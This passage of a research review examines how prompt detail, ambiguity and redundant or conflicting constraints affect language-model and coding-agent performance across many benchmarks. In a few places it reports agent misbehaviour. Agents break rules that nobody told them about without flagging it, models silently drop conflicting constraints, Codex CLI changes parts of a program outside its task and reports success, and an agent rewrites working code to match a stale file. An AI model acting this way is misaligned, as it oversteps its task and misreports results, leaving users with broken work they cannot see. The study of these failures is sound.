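| Goal | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| Context | 27.8% | 19.4% |
| Restrictions | 33.7% | 0.0% |

In all three cases, leaving information out did more harm than making it ambiguous. The difference was largest for restrictions, where failures were also the hardest to see. Agents that weren't told the restrictions finished 77.5% of tasks, about the same as with full instructions, but every one of those runs broke a rule that the prompt hadn't mentioned.

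The zero overstates how often agents would break unstated rules in ordinary work, because the researchers gave the agents tools that broke the rules, and many of the rules were so particular to the task that an agent had little chance of guessing them. A user in the same position would get finished work with no sign that anything was wrong.

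## What redundant and numerous constraints do to an answer

Stating a requirement usually makes a model more likely to meet it, but the extra text could also make the rest of the answer worse. Scores from an LLM judge can't reliably show whether this happens if the judge applies a different standard to answers to longer prompts. Problems with checkable solutions, such as sums, are a better test because adding requirements about style and length doesn't change the correct answer.

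### Adding constraints the model had already met

Qi et al. (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, tested redundant constraints on 21 models. They first gave each model a set of problems and kept only the ones it solved. From each successful answer they extracted five constraints, one each for length, keywords, style, method and structure. They then added the constraints to the original problem in random order and ran the same model again.

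Python scripts extracted the lengths and keywords, and a language model described the style, method and structure. Of 200 constraints checked by hand, 195 were consistent with the answers they came from. So the model had nearly always shown that it could solve the problem while meeting the constraints.

The resulting metric, SustainScore, is the share of these problems that the model still solves:

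SustainScore = E[ J(M(x ⊕ C)) ], over problems x that model M solved without constraints

Here C is the set of constraints taken from the model's own answer to x, and x ⊕ C is the problem with those constraints appended. J is 1 if the new answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and E is the average. A model that loses no accuracy when the constraints are added scores 100%.

The problems included 1,000 in mathematics, from school arithmetic to olympiad level, about 300 programming tasks, and 1,200 multi-hop questions, which require the model to combine several facts. The table shows SustainScores for selected models.

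| Model | Maths | Multi-hop questions | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 85.0% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.8% | 83.2% | 84.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.8% | 77.4% | 90.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.5% | 73.0% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.3% | 83.6% | 50.8% |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 89.9% | 66.5% | 38.2% |
| Average of all 21 models | 88.3% | 71.5% | 68.4% |

Following instructions well gave little protection. GPT-4.1 mini scored 90.9% on IFEval, a standard test of whether models obey checkable instructions, yet it lost half of its coding solutions.

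One of Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures was on a primary-school problem in which Bo has 40 crabs, Monic has 4 fewer than Bo, and Rani has 10 more than Monic. The correct total is 122 (40 + 36 + 46). The added constraints banned the word "metal" and required at least 18 full sentences, clear headings and step-by-step explanations. They also required the model to work out each person's number and then add them up.

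Claude wrote a long answer with headings and got all three crab counts right. It then wrote 40 + 36 + 46 = 86, which is the total for Bo and Rani alone. In a final section, it verified that Monic had 4 fewer crabs than Bo and that Rani had 10 more than Monic, but it didn't recheck the sum.

### Which constraints did the most harm

Qi and colleagues also added the constraints one at a time. The table gives the average SustainScore of the 15 smaller models, next to their average with all five constraints.

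| Task | Length | Keyword | Style | Method | Structure | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 87.5% | 89.0% | 89.6% | 90.4% | 90.3% | 87.0% |
| Multi-hop questions | 70.1% | 73.2% | 74.2% | 74.9% | 77.4% | 68.4% |
| Code | 73.9% | 70.0% | 83.0% | 86.9% | 87.4% | 63.9% |

Length and keyword constraints harmed answers the most overall. They are also the easiest to check, so a user who wants a verifiable specification may pick the constraints most likely to make the answer worse.

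In maths, a single constraint caused most of the loss that all five caused together. In a separate test of eight models, which required answers to include between 1 and 16 keywords, most of the decline similarly came with the first five. The models included over 94% of the keywords on average but solved only 84% of the problems, so checking only whether they met the constraints would have missed most of the decline.

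### How much of the loss is real

SustainScore exaggerates the harm because it counts problems that the model stops solving but not those it starts solving. Suppose a model always solves 70 problems out of 100, always fails 10, and solves about half of the other 20 under any given wording. It solves 80 on the first run. With a new wording, it again solves the 70 and about 10 of the borderline problems, but it had solved only about five of those 10 before. Its accuracy is still 80%, but its SustainScore is 75/80, or 94%.

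A control by Qi and colleagues suggests that longer wording alone caused part of the loss. They paraphrased the maths problems to make them as long as the constrained prompts without adding any demands. Six models averaged 94.6% on the paraphrases and 89.4% with the constraints, which leaves about 5 percentage points of the loss for the constraints themselves. Qi and colleagues call the loss from paraphrasing negligible, but it is about half of the total.

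They report no such control for the other tasks. The correction could be larger for multi-hop questions, because models originally solved only 13% to 45% of them and many of those successes were probably borderline.

Some of the loss in code also has little to do with reasoning. One task asked for a function called "are_intervals_intersecting", and an added constraint required a function or variable name to contain "close". Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a correct function but named it "are_close_intervals_intersecting", so it failed the test. The mistake would also break a user's program, but it was only in the name, and the constraint made it more likely. Keyword constraints did more harm in code than any other type, so there may be many such cases.

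*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) avoids the bias in SustainScore by comparing accuracy on all problems, including those the model originally failed. Each prompt combines a question with one formatting constraint, such as writing in capitals or ending with a set phrase.

| Task | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 93.3% → 85.9% | 87.8% → 84.4% | 94.4% → 83.3% |
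| Multiple-choice exams | 82.2% → 76.5% | 77.8% → 68.4% | 81.1% → 71.3% |
| Trivia | 88.8% → 88.9% | 92.2% → 91.5% | 91.1% → 90.7% |

The constraints barely affected accuracy on trivia, where the model mostly has to recall a fact, but lowered it on tasks that involve more reasoning. These constraints weren't redundant, though, since few models would write in capitals by default. The checker could also mark a correct arithmetic answer wrong if a numbered list followed it, because it took the last number in the response as the answer.

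Mittal's most dramatic result is a drop in o4-mini's score from 93% to 27%. It compares one arithmetic problem without a constraint to three problems with a constraint, so it doesn't measure the effect of the constraint alone. The same model scored 54% on five problems with a constraint, which is hard to explain if the constraint caused the low score on three.

### Why a redundant constraint might distract a model

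Qi and colleagues looked for an explanation in *attention*, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier text when it produces each new word. They measured how often words from the constraints were among the most heavily weighted, relative to the constraints' share of the text. A score of 2 would mean twice as often as expected. In maths, wrong answers had higher scores than right ones, and the gap grew towards the end of the answer.

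This fits the crab example, where Claude found the three numbers before making its mistake. But it doesn't establish that attention to the constraints causes errors, because a model that has trouble fitting its solution to the constraints might both attend to them more and make more mistakes. Telling models to put a correct solution first and the constraints second raised the average only from 89.4% to 89.9%, so any distraction isn't easy to remove with instructions.

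In a simpler task, instructions affected parts of the answer that they shouldn't have. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes tests in which models copy a meaningless text while replacing certain words according to a list of rules. GPT-4o mini often replaced words that no rule mentioned, usually with a word from one of the rules. Among answers that kept the original line lengths, such mistakes were more common than failures to make a required replacement. Two-thirds of the answers with an unwanted change had every required replacement correct, so a score for compliance with the rules would have rated them as perfect.

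### More detail in the same prompt

The experiment by Hossain and colleagues on restoring missing sentences is often a better guide to ordinary prompts, because it adds detail in steps. The score rose from 3.70 with a prompt that contained little beyond the text and its gap to 3.80 with a paragraph of guidance. That rise overstates the benefit of a specification, because a prompt that simply named the task scored 3.762, so the guidance added only about 0.04 points.

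The fall when the prompt included worked examples is weak evidence against detail itself. For the ten largest models, the fall was small, from 3.81 to 3.76.

The position of the gap made more difference. For these ten models, a paragraph of guidance raised the share of high-quality answers from 53.9% to 63.2% when the missing sentences came at the start of the text, but lowered it from 65.7% to 60.8% when they came at the end. One possible reason is that a model's basic training teaches it to continue text, so it can write an ending that way but has to work backwards from what follows to write an opening. If so, the guidance helped where the model's default was poor and hurt where it was already suitable, as Peng proposed for business and travel. But Hossain and colleagues didn't set out to test this.

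Using more specific words in a prompt is different from adding constraints. Schreiter (2024), in the thesis *Prompt Engineering: How Prompt Vocabulary affects Domain Knowledge*, replaced words in science, law, medicine and arithmetic questions with more or less specific alternatives, such as "poodle" for "dog". More specific words did not generally improve the answers, and more specific verbs hurt reasoning. Each of the four models did best within a middle range of specificity.

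Accuracy generally fell as more words were replaced, whether the new words were specific or vague. Mistral Large 2's accuracy fell most when all the replaceable nouns were swapped for less specific ones. The harm may therefore come mostly from words that don't fit the question. The thesis is a reason not to replace "dog" with "poodle" when the breed doesn't matter, but it isn't evidence that precise requests work badly.

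### Dozens of instructions at once

Yang and colleagues saw compliance fall as prompts grew to 19 requirements. Jaroslawicz and colleagues (2025) tested far more in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, asking 20 models to write a business report containing up to 500 required words. When all 500 were required, the best model included only 68% of them.

The models also declined in different ways. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), a review of this and similar tests, reports that o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed almost flawless up to a certain number of words and then got worse quickly. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined steadily, while GPT-4o fell sharply from the start.

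Newer models are much better at this. The software company Arize repeated the test in 2026 and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions in one year*. But demands to include a word are easy to combine with others, and models still struggle to follow a mixture of different rules.

In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked models to write a short essay that satisfied between 10 and 160 rules. Four rules set the word count, number of paragraphs, first word and closing sentence, and a fifth banned exclamation marks. The others required or banned particular words. The table shows how often the essay satisfied every rule.

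| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% |

These figures look worse than the results by Arize partly because a single miss fails the whole essay. If a model meets each of N rules with probability p, and the misses are independent, the chance of a perfect answer is:

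P(all rules met) = pᴺ

A model that meets 98% of rules would write a perfect essay 67% of the time with 20 rules and 20% of the time with 80. Claude Sonnet 5's results imply that it met about 99.4% of rules when there were 10, 98.6% when there were 20 and 96.5% when there were 40. Its success rate per rule therefore fell as rules were added, but much more slowly than the table suggests. Whether a missed rule matters depends on the rule, since leaving out one keyword rarely spoils a report but overlooking an allergy can make a menu dangerous.

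Eliav didn't grade the essays for quality, but when the rules came as prose or a table, some of Gemini's responses contained no essay, only the end of what looked like the model's own check of the rules. With 80 rules, Gemini's compliance was 11 percentage points lower with prose and 15 lower with a table than with plain text. The other four models showed differences of at most 2.5 points, so the problem seems specific to Gemini.

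Real instructions contain fewer constraints but harder ones. The prompts in *AGENTIF* (2025), which come from AI agent applications, average 1,723 words and about 12 constraints. Kutomanov reports that even the best model followed fewer than 30% of the prompts completely. Most of these tests count how many rules a model obeys, which is useful only if the count is reliable. In another test that Kutomanov reviews, an LLM judge passed 65.7% of answers to prompts with ten instructions, while a program that checked the same kind of instructions passed 21.3%.

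### Constraints that conflict

Conflict can't explain much of the loss from redundant constraints, because one answer had already met all five. It probably matters more when a user or a template supplies the constraints. In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) found that tension between instructions is an important reason compliance falls as instructions are added, even with ten or fewer. For example, a prompt might ask for a detailed explanation of quantum computing in 200 words, which leaves little room for detail.

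When constraints contradict each other, models often don't point out the conflict. *ConInstruct* (2025) tested models on contradictory constraints and found that many satisfied only some of them without telling the user. Claude models mentioned conflicts more often as the number of conflicts rose, but still frequently answered without mentioning them.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models*, measure how much one constraint interferes with another by generating several answers to the same prompt:

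interference of A with B = (average score on B − average score on B when A is met) / average score on B

Suppose a model's explanations score an average of 0.8 for detail, but only 0.4 when they stay under 200 words. The interference is (0.8 − 0.4) / 0.8 = 0.5. When interference is above 0.3, the method has a model write a *bridge constraint*, an extra instruction that makes the two demands easier to combine. For a comprehensive answer within 200 words, the instruction might be to use sections with bullet points for the key details.

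On three tests of instruction following, GPT-4o resolved 28.5% to 41.2% of conflicts between constraints when given the original prompt, and 73.9% to 84.6% with the full method. An additional constraint can therefore help when it tells the model how to reconcile the others. But on IFEval, the share of constraints met rose from 78.9% to 84.5% without these bridges and to 88.7% with them, so they account for less than half of the gain. The rest came from other parts of the method, which also analyses and reorganises the prompt.

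Reasoning before answering made little difference on its own. With the original prompts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode met 79.5% of IFEval constraints and Gemini 2.5 Pro met 78.2%, about the same as GPT-4o. Zhao and colleagues report the share of resolved conflicts only for GPT-4o, so the reasoning models might have handled conflicts better. Recent models may notice conflicts more often. In Li and colleagues' test of impossible requests, which was designed to elicit a compromise, GPT-6 Astra recognised every time that the limits had to change.

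### Clear tasks with little to clarify

A problem like the one about crabs has one reading and one right answer, so constraints on style and length don't clarify it. They can still lead to mistakes, which makes it more plausible that some of Peng's travel guides really got worse. The effect on the guides was probably small. In the paraphrase test, the constraints lowered the six older models' maths scores by about 5 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost only 3.3% of its maths solutions before any correction for the change of wording. A single slip can also fail a maths problem, while a guide to Tokyo with one wrong opening time is still mostly useful.

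Qi and colleagues tested no ambiguous requests, so their results are compatible with two versions of the ambiguity theory. In the first, constraints distract a model less when the request is ambiguous. In the second, they distract it just as much, but the specification also states an audience and purpose, which helps the answer more than the distraction harms it.

*DETAIL Matters* (Kim, 2025) tested GPT-4 and o3-mini on 30 reasoning tasks. GPT-4 wrote a detailed version of each task and then two vaguer ones. The detailed version raised accuracy from 45% to 92% in maths and from 50% to 86% on logic puzzles, but only from 52% to 54% on decisions, such as ethical dilemmas. This looks like the reverse of Peng's pattern, since accuracy improved least on the open-ended decisions.

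The comparison is weak evidence about ambiguity, however. Kim told GPT-4 to "remove guidance and constraints" to make the prompts vaguer. In a maths problem, this can remove a fact the answer depends on, as in the example of Janet's eggs. Decisions often have no single right answer, so the score may mostly reflect whether the model agreed with the solution GPT-4 had written. Each kind also had only six tasks, and nobody checked them by hand.

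A direct test would need clear and ambiguous versions of the same request. Each version would be tested with no constraints, with redundant constraints, and with constraints that supply missing information. Judges would score every answer against a description of the user's needs written beforehand. If ambiguity matters only because it gives a specification more to clarify, redundant constraints should harm answers to both versions about equally, and informative constraints should help the ambiguous version more.

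## Experiments that remove detail from coding and research tasks

Researchers can check answers to programming tasks, as with arithmetic problems, without an LLM judge. They run the finished program against *hidden tests*, which the model never sees and which stay the same however long the prompt is.

Hidden tests can reject a working program because it uses a different function name or error message from the one they check for. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) found that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 solved far fewer tasks without the added requirements and interface descriptions, partly because the tests accepted only a narrow set of solutions. A drop in the score can therefore overstate the harm to a user who would accept any program that works.

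### Deleting a constraint from programming problems

Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, tested ten models on two sets of Python problems. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, and all were old by December 2026. The first set, HumanEval, has 164 short problems, each with a function's name and inputs and a description of about 230 characters. The second set has 1,055 programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench, which repeat much of the same information in the description, the input limits, the format rules and the worked examples.

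GPT-5 mini altered each problem in three ways. The table shows the average change in the share of problems solved, in percentage points.

| Alteration | Example | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting one constraint | "Insert a number between every two consecutive elements" loses everything after "number" | −11.8 | −0.9 |
| Vaguer wording | "Sort" becomes "arrange" | −7.1 | −0.2 |
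| Typos and formatting noise | A misspelled word or a missing colon | −1.5 | −0.4 |

Akli and colleagues attribute the contrast to redundancy. One LiveCodeBench problem asks for the smallest possible sum of five distinct positive integers, no two of which add up to 4. After the words "distinct positive" are deleted, the prompt still gives the correct sum, 18. Five 1s would add to only 5, so a model that checks this sum can infer that repeats aren't allowed.

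The deletions may also have differed in importance. Deleting "between every two consecutive elements" removes the main requirement from the HumanEval instruction, leaving only an example to show it. Many of the LiveCodeBench deletions that the paper describes removed an upper limit on input size.

### Repairs and breakages

The small average changes on LiveCodeBench conceal many changes in both directions. Call it a *repair* when a model fails the original problem and solves the altered one, and a *breakage* when the reverse happens. These are the totals for the ten models:

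| Alteration | Problems | Repairs | Breakages | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaguer wording | HumanEval | 79 | 195 | 0.40 |
| Vaguer wording | LiveCodeBench | 411 | 430 | 0.99 |
| Deletion | HumanEval | 47 | 240 | 0.20 |
| Deletion | LiveCodeBench | 294 | 387 | 0.89 |

On LiveCodeBench, repairs and breakages nearly cancel out when the wording is vaguer, but less so when a constraint is missing. In the missing-constraint case, the ratio of repairs to breakages averages 0.89 across ten ratios, but one weak model with 24 repairs and 12 breakages raises that average. Pooling the counts gives 294 repairs and 387 breakages, a ratio of 0.76. Deleting a constraint also lowered GPT-5 mini's score from 52.5% to 48.5%, which is not a negligible loss.

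Akli and colleagues conclude that rich prompts make models robust, but their figures support this less than the ratios suggest. The models originally solved 73% of problems on HumanEval and 24% on LiveCodeBench, so LiveCodeBench had many more failures that a changed prompt could fix. Of the problems they had originally solved, the models failed 16% on HumanEval and 17% on LiveCodeBench when the wording was made vaguer, and 20% and 15% when a constraint was deleted. By this measure, LiveCodeBench's longer prompts gave a little protection against a missing constraint and none against vague wording.

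The repairs are not clear evidence that less detail helps, either. The paper's totals imply that typos and formatting noise repaired 296 LiveCodeBench solutions, about as many as deletion did. Noise doesn't remove any requirements, so many of the repairs may have occurred on borderline problems, where any change to the prompt could change whether the solution is correct.

Akli and colleagues give more weight to problems on which at least two models improved. There were 69 of these with vaguer wording and 27 with a deletion. In 47 of the 96 cases, no other model got worse. But if each model's improvements had been spread randomly across the problems, two or more models would have improved on about 58 problems with vaguer wording and about 31 with a deletion. The observed numbers are close to these, so the overlap is weak evidence that the original prompts were misleading.

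### A bound on road length

Individual cases can still show how a detail might mislead a model. In one LiveCodeBench problem, roads connect a number of cities, with only one route between any two, and the program must find the shortest trip that visits them all. In the worked example, the roads have a total length of 9. Driving every road out and back would take 18. The traveller doesn't have to return, however, and can save the most by starting and finishing at the two cities that are farthest apart, which are 7 apart. The answer is:

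2 × 9 − 7 = 11

The model's program instead subtracted the longest single road, of length 4, and got 14. The researchers then deleted the line limiting road lengths to 10⁹. With the shorter prompt, the model searched for the two most distant cities and solved the problem.

Akli and colleagues think that the bound, together with a warning about overflow in one of the examples, led the model to use a memorised shortcut. *Overflow* happens when a number is too large for the space a program has set aside for it. Python's integers grow as needed, so the bound was redundant here.

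The explanation is plausible but doubtful. The shortcut fails whenever there are more than two cities, even when all the roads meet in one city, which is the case it is supposed to handle, so it is an odd thing for a model to have memorised. The deletion also seems to have left the overflow warning in place.

### Other misleading cues

Akli and colleagues looked for causes in 54 cases where deleting a constraint led Claude Sonnet 4 to a correct program:

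| Suspected effect of the deleted constraint | Cases |
|---|---|
| The model read the input in the wrong format | 21 |
| The model chose the wrong algorithm | 19 |
| The model attempted an optimisation and made a mistake in it | 9 |
| No apparent link | 4 |
| The model reused an unsuitable template | 1 |

In the largest group, the algorithm was always correct. Claude seems to have associated the style of the constraint with a contest site that supplies input in a different format. This is a real failure, but it has no obvious counterpart in a request for a report.

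They examined 52 cases in which a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, went from a wrong answer to a right one when the prompt was worded more vaguely. New variable names and more general terms accounted for 14 cases each. In one problem about exchanging currencies, the model worked backwards through the countries and got 3 instead of 5. When the prompt said "resource" instead of "currency", it correctly worked forwards. The remaining causes included new function names, softer descriptions of the algorithm and clearer wording of the input or constraints, so a few of the "vaguer" prompts may have helped by being clearer.

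The main limitation is that the researchers identified these causes by reading successful cases afterwards. Someone who reads 52 repairs looking for a misleading word will probably find one in most of them, and might find equally convincing explanations based on helpful words in the breakages. Each list also comes from a single model. The researchers call the work exploratory and say confirming the causes would take controlled experiments. One such experiment would put only the suspected cue back into the prompt and run the model many times, to see whether the mistake returns more often than with a neutral sentence of the same length.

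### Vaguer questions for research agents

Research reports have no hidden tests, so *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* used Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge every report against criteria for the full question, even when the agent had seen only a vaguer version.

To find out what people omit, the team collected two weeks of questions from three junior researchers, who rewrote each question until they were satisfied with the report. In 176 cases, the final version contained information that the first one lacked. About 45% of the first versions lacked scope, such as a period, place or population, 37% lacked a precise technical term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer, such as a comparison or a format.

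GPT-5.4 mini then removed these kinds of information from nearly 900 benchmark questions, one kind at a time and all together. The table shows the results for ResearchQA, one of the three benchmarks, when all of this information was missing. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Agent | Full question | Vague question | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Showed no awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.791 | 0.294 | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
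| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 0.610 | 0.215 | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.840 | 0.334 | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

On the other two benchmarks, scores fell by between 26% and 53%. GPT-5.4's loss may be partly due to its tendency to ask questions, since a reply that only asks a question would presumably score poorly. In three of the four conditions, agents that stated an assumption lost more than agents that didn't notice anything missing, perhaps because agents mainly notice large gaps.

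Removing only the scope or only the technical terms also lowered most scores significantly. Removing preferences usually had a smaller effect that could be due to chance. These results are a reason to fill in a template's fields for place and period before those for length and tone. But the criteria mostly concern content, so the scores might not reflect whether a report has the wrong format.

The share of citations that supported the agents' claims hardly changed. With all the details removed, it went from 50.5% to 50.9% for DR Tulu and from 70.9% to 68.8% for GPT-5.4. A reader who checked the sources would therefore not discover that the report had answered a different question.

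One question was about inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, for patients who bleed after tonsil removal. When the question no longer mentioned tonsils, DR Tulu wrote mostly about patients who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. The second report might be excellent for a lung specialist. The ambiguity theory predicts this result, because readers who need different answers could ask the same shorter question.

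Vague wording did no harm when the agent could guess the missing term. In a question about purifying biogas, "a base" replaced "sodium hydroxide" and "a mineral adsorbent" replaced "zeolite". The agent, DR Tulu, still discussed both substances, along with some alternatives, and its score rose from 0.59 to 0.84. One example isn't enough to conclude that vaguer questions improve reports, but the original terms were evidently almost redundant.

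### Software issues with missing details

Coding agents often start from an *issue*, a user's report of a bug or request for a feature. Many experiments use SWE-bench, a collection of real issues from public Python projects, each with tests that check the fix.

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, had GPT-4o reduce 500 clear issues to vague summaries. All six models they tested fixed fewer bugs from the summaries than from the full issues. Letting the models question a simulated user who knew the details raised success by up to 74% over the summaries alone. With these questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full issues.

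The design exaggerates how much ordinary vagueness reduces agents' success. The researchers told GPT-4o to make the summaries too abstract for an agent to solve the issue, and they gave agents in the full condition extra hints from the developers' discussion.

Some agents also learned which files to change by asking, a redundant detail because an agent can find the files by searching the code. Claude Sonnet 3.5 fixed 59.5% of issues when it asked for the location and 37.9% when it didn't. For the newer Sonnet 4, the figures were 67.2% and 60.8%, and Qwen 3 Coder did slightly worse with the location. The models chose when to ask, so the issues they asked about may differ from the rest, but the pattern suggests a detail can become redundant as models improve.

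*Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) describes a milder test, which removed one to three kinds of information from each issue. An agent running on Seed OSS 36B, an open model, solved 43.8% of the full issues and 23.7% of the shortened ones. Error information, such as a message showing where the program crashed, was most strongly associated with success, followed by details of how to implement the fix and then a description of the expected behaviour, though the estimates were too uncertain to establish the order.

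Missing facts explain these losses better than ambiguity does. A user who reports that "the program crashes when I save" clearly wants the crash to stop. An error message helps because it shows the agent where to look.

Recent models still benefit from such facts. In *SWE-sweep* (2026), agents search whole projects for bugs that nobody has described to them. GPT-5.6 Sol resolved 19.2% of 684 bugs when told which lines the correct fixes had changed, and 75.3% when given the original issue reports, which described what was going wrong.

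### Instruction files for coding agents

Many software projects also include an instruction file, often called AGENTS.md, which coding agents read before every task. It might describe the project's layout, the commands for running tests and the preferred style. Unlike an issue, it contains no information about the particular task.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, compared agents with and without these files. The table shows what share of 138 new tasks the agents solved. The tasks came from projects whose developers had already written such a file.

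| Model | No file | File written by the model | File written by developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

Instruction files written by developers raised the success rate by 2.4 points on average, and files written by the models lowered it by about 2 points, but both changes could be due to chance. The models' files did raise costs by more than 20%. Agents acted on the instructions, using a tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the instruction file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. With instruction files, they also ran more tests and read more of the other files, without reliably solving more tasks.

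A good explanation for this is that the agents were apparently already getting the same information from the projects' other documentation. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted that documentation, the model-written files raised success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developer-written files.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, found no clear effect on newer models either. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 53.3% of attempts without the file and 55.6% with it, while GPT-5.5 passed 58.8% without it and 56.9% with it. With only 15 to 17 tasks per agent, the study could easily have missed a real effect of 10 percentage points. Khatri also examined the near misses and found programming mistakes that no fact in the file would have prevented.

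One fact did change how an agent worked. When a project's file warned that the full test suite takes over 20 minutes, Claude ran the suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7. That saved time without improving the code. This might help explain why, in Khatri's summary, *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) found the files reduced running time, while Gloaguen and colleagues found they raised costs.

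More instructions don't reliably help, even when an agent's only source is its instruction file. Polandra, Higo and Kula (2026), in *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation*, asked agents to rebuild five small Python libraries from a file alone, using all 31 combinations of five kinds of instruction. Only 13% of GPT-5.4's versions passed every test, and Gemma 4, a smaller open model, produced none that did. Files with all five kinds were not consistently the best. GPT-5.4 had its highest rate of full passes with steps for rebuilding the library, and Gemma had its highest rate of partial passes with descriptions of functions.

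### Instructions that mislead

An instruction file can make an agent's work much worse when a rule is too broad or out of date. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), four agents worked with the same rules file. Three scored within 2.5 points of their usual results on hidden tests, but the pass rate of OpenAI's Codex CLI fell by a third. Codex had taken a rule about handling repeated requests and applied it to parts of the program that the task didn't mention, and then reported success.

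The researcher considers that reading of the rule defensible. The longer prompt was therefore ambiguous in a way the task alone was not, because the file didn't make clear how far the rule extended.

*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested instruction files that no longer matched the project. Claude Code followed the existing code in 7.5% of choices and Codex CLI in 0.8%. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the old file, and in 17 of those the project's original tests then failed. Adding one sentence to the instructions raised the share of choices that followed the code to 94.4% for Claude Code and 88.3% for Codex CLI, and stopped the rewriting.

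That sentence specified which of two conflicting sources the agents should trust, so this added detail solved a problem that earlier detail had caused.

### The same tasks with clearer issues

Gloaguen and colleagues also ran a nearly direct test of the ambiguity theory. They had a model rewrite SWE-bench issues in more detail, then tested the original and detailed versions with and without an instruction file written by a model.

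| Model | Original issue | Original issue + file | Detailed issue | Detailed issue + file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.0% | 54.9% | 70.8% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 30.3% | 32.4% | 46.9% | 44.9% |

The detailed issues raised success by 12 to 17 points, but part of that gain may come from the fact that the model wrote them with access to the correct fix, which few users have. Its instructions were not to reveal the fix, but it could still use it to choose details that would matter.

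The instruction file did slightly worse when the issue was already detailed. With the file, GPT-5.2 scored about 2 points lower on the original issues and 4 lower on the detailed ones, while Qwen scored 2 points higher on the original issues and 2 lower on the detailed ones. This fits the ambiguity theory, under which general instructions should help less once the task is clear. But each score has a margin of error of several points, so the pattern could easily be chance. The gain from describing the task itself was much larger than any effect of the file.

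## How to judge the ambiguity of a task before writing the prompt

If a specification helps most when a request is ambiguous, users need a way to judge ambiguity before writing the specification. Methods range from looking the task up in a list to having a model answer many clarified versions of the request. Researchers have tested most of them on short factual questions, which are easier to score than reports and itineraries, so it is uncertain how well they work for such documents.

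### Sorting tasks by domain

After his first experiment, Peng proposed a list for deciding when to use his template:

| Ambiguity | Tasks |
|---|---|
| High | Professional analysis, technical consulting, research design, legal analysis, medical information |
| Medium | Technical explanations, educational content, creative briefs |
| Low | Travel itineraries, common FAQ answers, simple translation, factual lookups |

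He recommends promoting the template in professional software and making it optional for common consumer tasks.

The list is quick to use, but little evidence supports it. Peng's experiment covered business, technical and travel tasks, so he was guessing where translation and factual lookups belong. His placement of factual lookups looks wrong, because annotators for AmbigQA, a dataset of real search questions, found several plausible answers to over half of the questions. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, give the example of asking when *MasterChef Junior* starts in 2018, which has different answers in the United States and Britain.

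Even an accurate domain label would be too coarse to show whether a particular request is ambiguous. "Travel" covers both a five-day guide to Tokyo and "Plan a vacation in Europe", and Peng's papers are inconsistent about whether travel tasks are ambiguous. Translation is on his list of low-ambiguity domains, but a user with a foreign document might type "help me work on this text". *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) uses that sentence as an example of an unclear goal, because the user could want a translation or a summary. Some business requests are also clear, such as converting a sales table from euros to dollars at a stated rate.

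A task's domain gives a reasonable first guess at how ambiguous it is, but the wording of the request and the variety of people who might send it are better evidence.

### Listing the readings

A user can also list several things the request could mean, sketch the best answer to each, and check whether the answers differ, because the ambiguity is harmless if they don't.

Su and Cardie's categories of ambiguous questions can serve as a checklist. A question may leave out the time ("Who was the president?") or the place, or use a name that several people share. It may concern a work with several versions, such as the three films of *Annie*. Its scope may be unclear, as in a question about where fighting happened in the First World War, which could refer to a continent, a front or a single battle. Its wording may also have two meanings. The checklist leaves out the reader and the purpose, which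 are the main omissions in "analyze the online education market", so anyone planning a document will need to add both.

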